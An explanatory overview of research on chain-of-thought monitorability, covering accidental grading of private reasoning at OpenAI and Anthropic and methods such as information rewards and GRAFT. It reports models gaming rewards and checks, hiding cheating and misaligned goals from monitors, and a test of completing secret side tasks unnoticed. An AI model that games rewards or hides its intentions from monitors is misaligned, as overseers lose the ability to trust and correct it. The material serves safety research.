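In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll, Baker and other colleagues at OpenAI restated the company's "ongoing commitment" not to directly optimize the private reasoning of its leading models. OpenAI later built a system to detect violations automatically and scanned its past training runs. It found that graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, had seen private reasoning during part of several recent models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

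OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that the models were still about as easy to monitor. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

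In separate experiments, OpenAI graded private reasoning on purpose to see whether this changed properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. It did not, at the amounts of training OpenAI tried. All but one of the experiments graded more samples than had been graded by accident in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models.

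### What the score could miss

The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only then. The share of all trajectories that receive this pressure is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million

The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reason as before. The monitorability score would then stay constant, because the evaluations behind it mostly test for other things. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

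OpenAI's comparison could also have missed a small effect on the graders. Two graders that never see the reasoning will sometimes disagree because their instructions differ. If they disagree 3% of the time, researchers could easily miss a further 1% caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood guessed that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The affected text could then amount to 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens, and the pressure could exceed that in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

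The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such statements at perhaps 3%. Even if they had, monitors would probably detect a harmful action, because the model would still reason about how to carry it out. The main loss would be early evidence of bad goals. Experiments that plant a rare, worrying statement in a model's reasoning and then grade it lightly would test for this suppression better than the experiments on common properties did.

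The review also depends on trusting OpenAI, which answered the reviewer's most important questions but did not publish all its evidence. The reviewer said the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

### A larger exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, preference models had access too. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

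Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One relevant test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long private reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That increase may reflect greater general ability. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the error, because the previous model, Opus 4.6, was also trained with it.

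Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026) criticized Anthropic's processes because an earlier, separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood suggested having someone read 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all samples contain private reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. To detect such rare errors, developers could automatically change only the reasoning in a sample and see whether the reward changes.

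The problem continued in later models. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company hoped new controls would reduce the rate to below 0.1%.

Anthropic's stated policy is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic does not train against monitors that read private reasoning, apart from the technical error and some filters on earlier models' transcripts that it used as training data. But it relies less on such monitors, because it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that if a topic is missing from the text, the model probably hasn't worked through it in a long series of steps, because a model needs to write such steps down to benefit from them. In a test on mathematics problems,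 replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its accuracy, which suggests that the wording contained no hidden code.

### Rewards for outputs change the reasoning too

Private reasoning may become misleading even if it is never graded. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three tasks with loopholes. In one, a mathematics task, the answer check accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In two of the three tasks, policies rewarded only for their output learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the loophole. The accuracy of the monitor reading that reasoning fell sharply.

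The mathematics task shows that a developer can follow the no-grading rule and still end up with misleading reasoning. The example is artificial, though, because the researchers had hinted at the loophole in the instructions.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that ordinary training affects Claude's reasoning more than the accidental grading did. He thinks Claude models don't distinguish strongly between private reasoning and visible output, so training on how answers look also changes how the reasoning looks. A new model may also learn habits from older models' transcripts. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on such transcripts, and that they trace back through a chain of models to some that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

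Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two signs that models are becoming harder to monitor, which are how well they perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call both signs imperfect measures, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

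Others have reported signs of this in current models. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models showed a weakening of several of the properties that make monitoring possible.

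### Training reasoning to be informative

If private reasoning changes anyway, developers might do better to shape it deliberately. DeepSeek did this mildly when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in the right language. OpenAI's 2025 experiments found that light pressure on the reasoning could improve both performance and behaviour, but the researchers warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions.

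Readable reasoning can still omit steps that led to the output. Anwar and colleagues had a language model rate their policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how fully the reasoning explains how the policy reached its output. Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case, but coverage varied widely.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Formal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
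| Output only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Output, plus a reward for satisfying the monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Both, plus an information reward | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The middle row is a reason for caution about such ratings. Rewarding policies for satisfying the monitor raised coverage in two of the three tasks, but the monitor became worse at detecting cheating in all three, so reasoning that looks complete to one judge can still mislead another.

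The information reward does not ask whether the reasoning looks good. It measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the output. For a prompt x, the policy writes n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ with output oᵢ is

log P(oᵢ given x and zᵢ) − log [average over all n chains zₖ of P(oᵢ given x and zₖ)]

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be log 1 = 0, because reading the chain wouldn't help anyone predict it.

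This reward estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can gain from reading the reasoning in addition to the prompt:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information)

Information here means what the reasoning reveals about the monitored property, such as cheating. If this information is 0.02, even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points. The reward increases information about the whole output, which may include many details unrelated to cheating.

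In the experiments, adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate on coding and mathematics, even though the policies were also rewarded for satisfying the monitor. Cheating disappeared from the coding task over time and never became common in mathematics. The reward helped less with the formal statements, where cheating fell but continued.

A policy could game this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the team trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 3.8% of its chains contained the answer at least twice. When the instructions said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%. A judge labelled only about 1% of the responses as deliberate gaming, but the increase in copying is reason to doubt that the reward would stay safe with models that understand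 how developers score them.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a version of the same reward to restore monitorability lost during other training. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the information reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

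They also tried to repair a smaller policy that had learned to conceal its cheating. The repair raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, though the monitor still missed most of it. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so the extra length explains little of the improvement.

These methods reward private reasoning, so they break the rule against grading it. But they give the policy no information about which thoughts a monitor flags, and the repair method uses no monitor at all. No one yet knows whether that difference is enough to keep a leading model's reasoning honest.

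### Keeping shown solutions and private reasoning apart

Step scoring conflicts much less with leaving private reasoning ungraded if developers score only the steps of the solution a model shows, so that people can follow and endorse them. The DeepMind and OpenAI studies of 2022 and 2023 scored only solutions that readers could see.

In the water tank problem, a model might privately cancel the 6s in 16/64 and then show a proper division by 16. A step scorer would reward the shown solution, which is correct and useful to a reader. Only the private text would reveal the cancellation. If the developer also graded that text, the model might stop cancelling digits, or it might keep doing so without writing it down.

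Under this arrangement, step scores cannot be relied on to show how a model reached its answer, which was one of the hopes for them, because the solution a model shows may be a tidy reconstruction. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their behaviour, the models' answers were less informative to monitors than the private reasoning before them.

The reward for the shown solution still shapes the private reasoning. If the step scorer has a flaw, the policy's private reasoning may include a plan to exploit it. This is less harmful than exploiting the flaw with no written plan, since a monitor can read the plan.

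The conflict remains for scorers designed for long chains of thought, such as those in *Beyond the First Error*. A developer who trains a policy on scores from one of them is grading the policy's private reasoning. If the developer uses the scorer only to show a human reader where mistakes are likely, it puts no training pressure on that reasoning.

### Using a monitor without changing the reward

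Penalizing detected cheating can teach the policy to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, in which the monitor's output determines which parts of the network learn from an attempt but doesn't change the attempt's reward.

One method adds two small sets of parameters, called the retain and forget adapters, to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The policy uses both adapters during training. If the monitor flags an attempt, training on that attempt updates only the forget adapter. Otherwise, it updates both. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter, which should also remove the cheating. The developer also trains the retain adapter alone, usually on a similar task without loopholes, so that the model still works after the removal.

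A toy task shows how this differs from a penalty. A model answers simple questions, such as what color a banana is. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and, because of a flaw, 0.1 for adding a word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed".

| Answer | Reward | With a penalty for flagged answers | With GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both adapters learn |
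| "A banana is actually yellow." | 1.1 | Less than 1.1 | Only the forget adapter learns |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | 1.1 | 1.1 | Both adapters learn |

With the penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. GRAFT gives "actually" and "indeed" the same reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to the word the monitor misses. The team trained a 135-million-parameter model on six tasks like this, and GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method they tried.

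They also trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it returned both a solution and the code that tested it. The monitor could detect only one of several ways to cheat. A model trained with a penalty for detected cheating stopped using that trick but cheated in another way in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem solved. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the team removed the forget adapter and almost never afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one was removed, so the monitor's decisions did help reduce cheating.

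Surprisingly, this also stops undetected cheating, even though the retain adapter learns from every attempt that the monitor misses. In the arithmetic task, the policy already earned full reward from the detectable trick, so there was little training pressure to discover others. That can't explain the toy tasks in which undetected cheating continued throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may learn cheating in general and leave the retain adapter less to learn, but they call their evidence limited.

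GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If the policy cheats in every attempt, the retain adapter has no honest attempts to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and are then lost when it is removed. Without separate training for the retain adapter, performance fell almost to zero on two of the six toy tasks.

The largest model that the team trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters, and it completed each task in a single turn. The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate stored attempts, with only one training run per method. When told to cheat on 99 coding tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated so rarely that the test could hardly distinguish the methods.

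Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their monitors for reinforcement learning were simple programs with known blind spots, so the experiments didn't test whether a language model could read private reasoning and route the flagged attempts without teaching the policy to hide its intentions.
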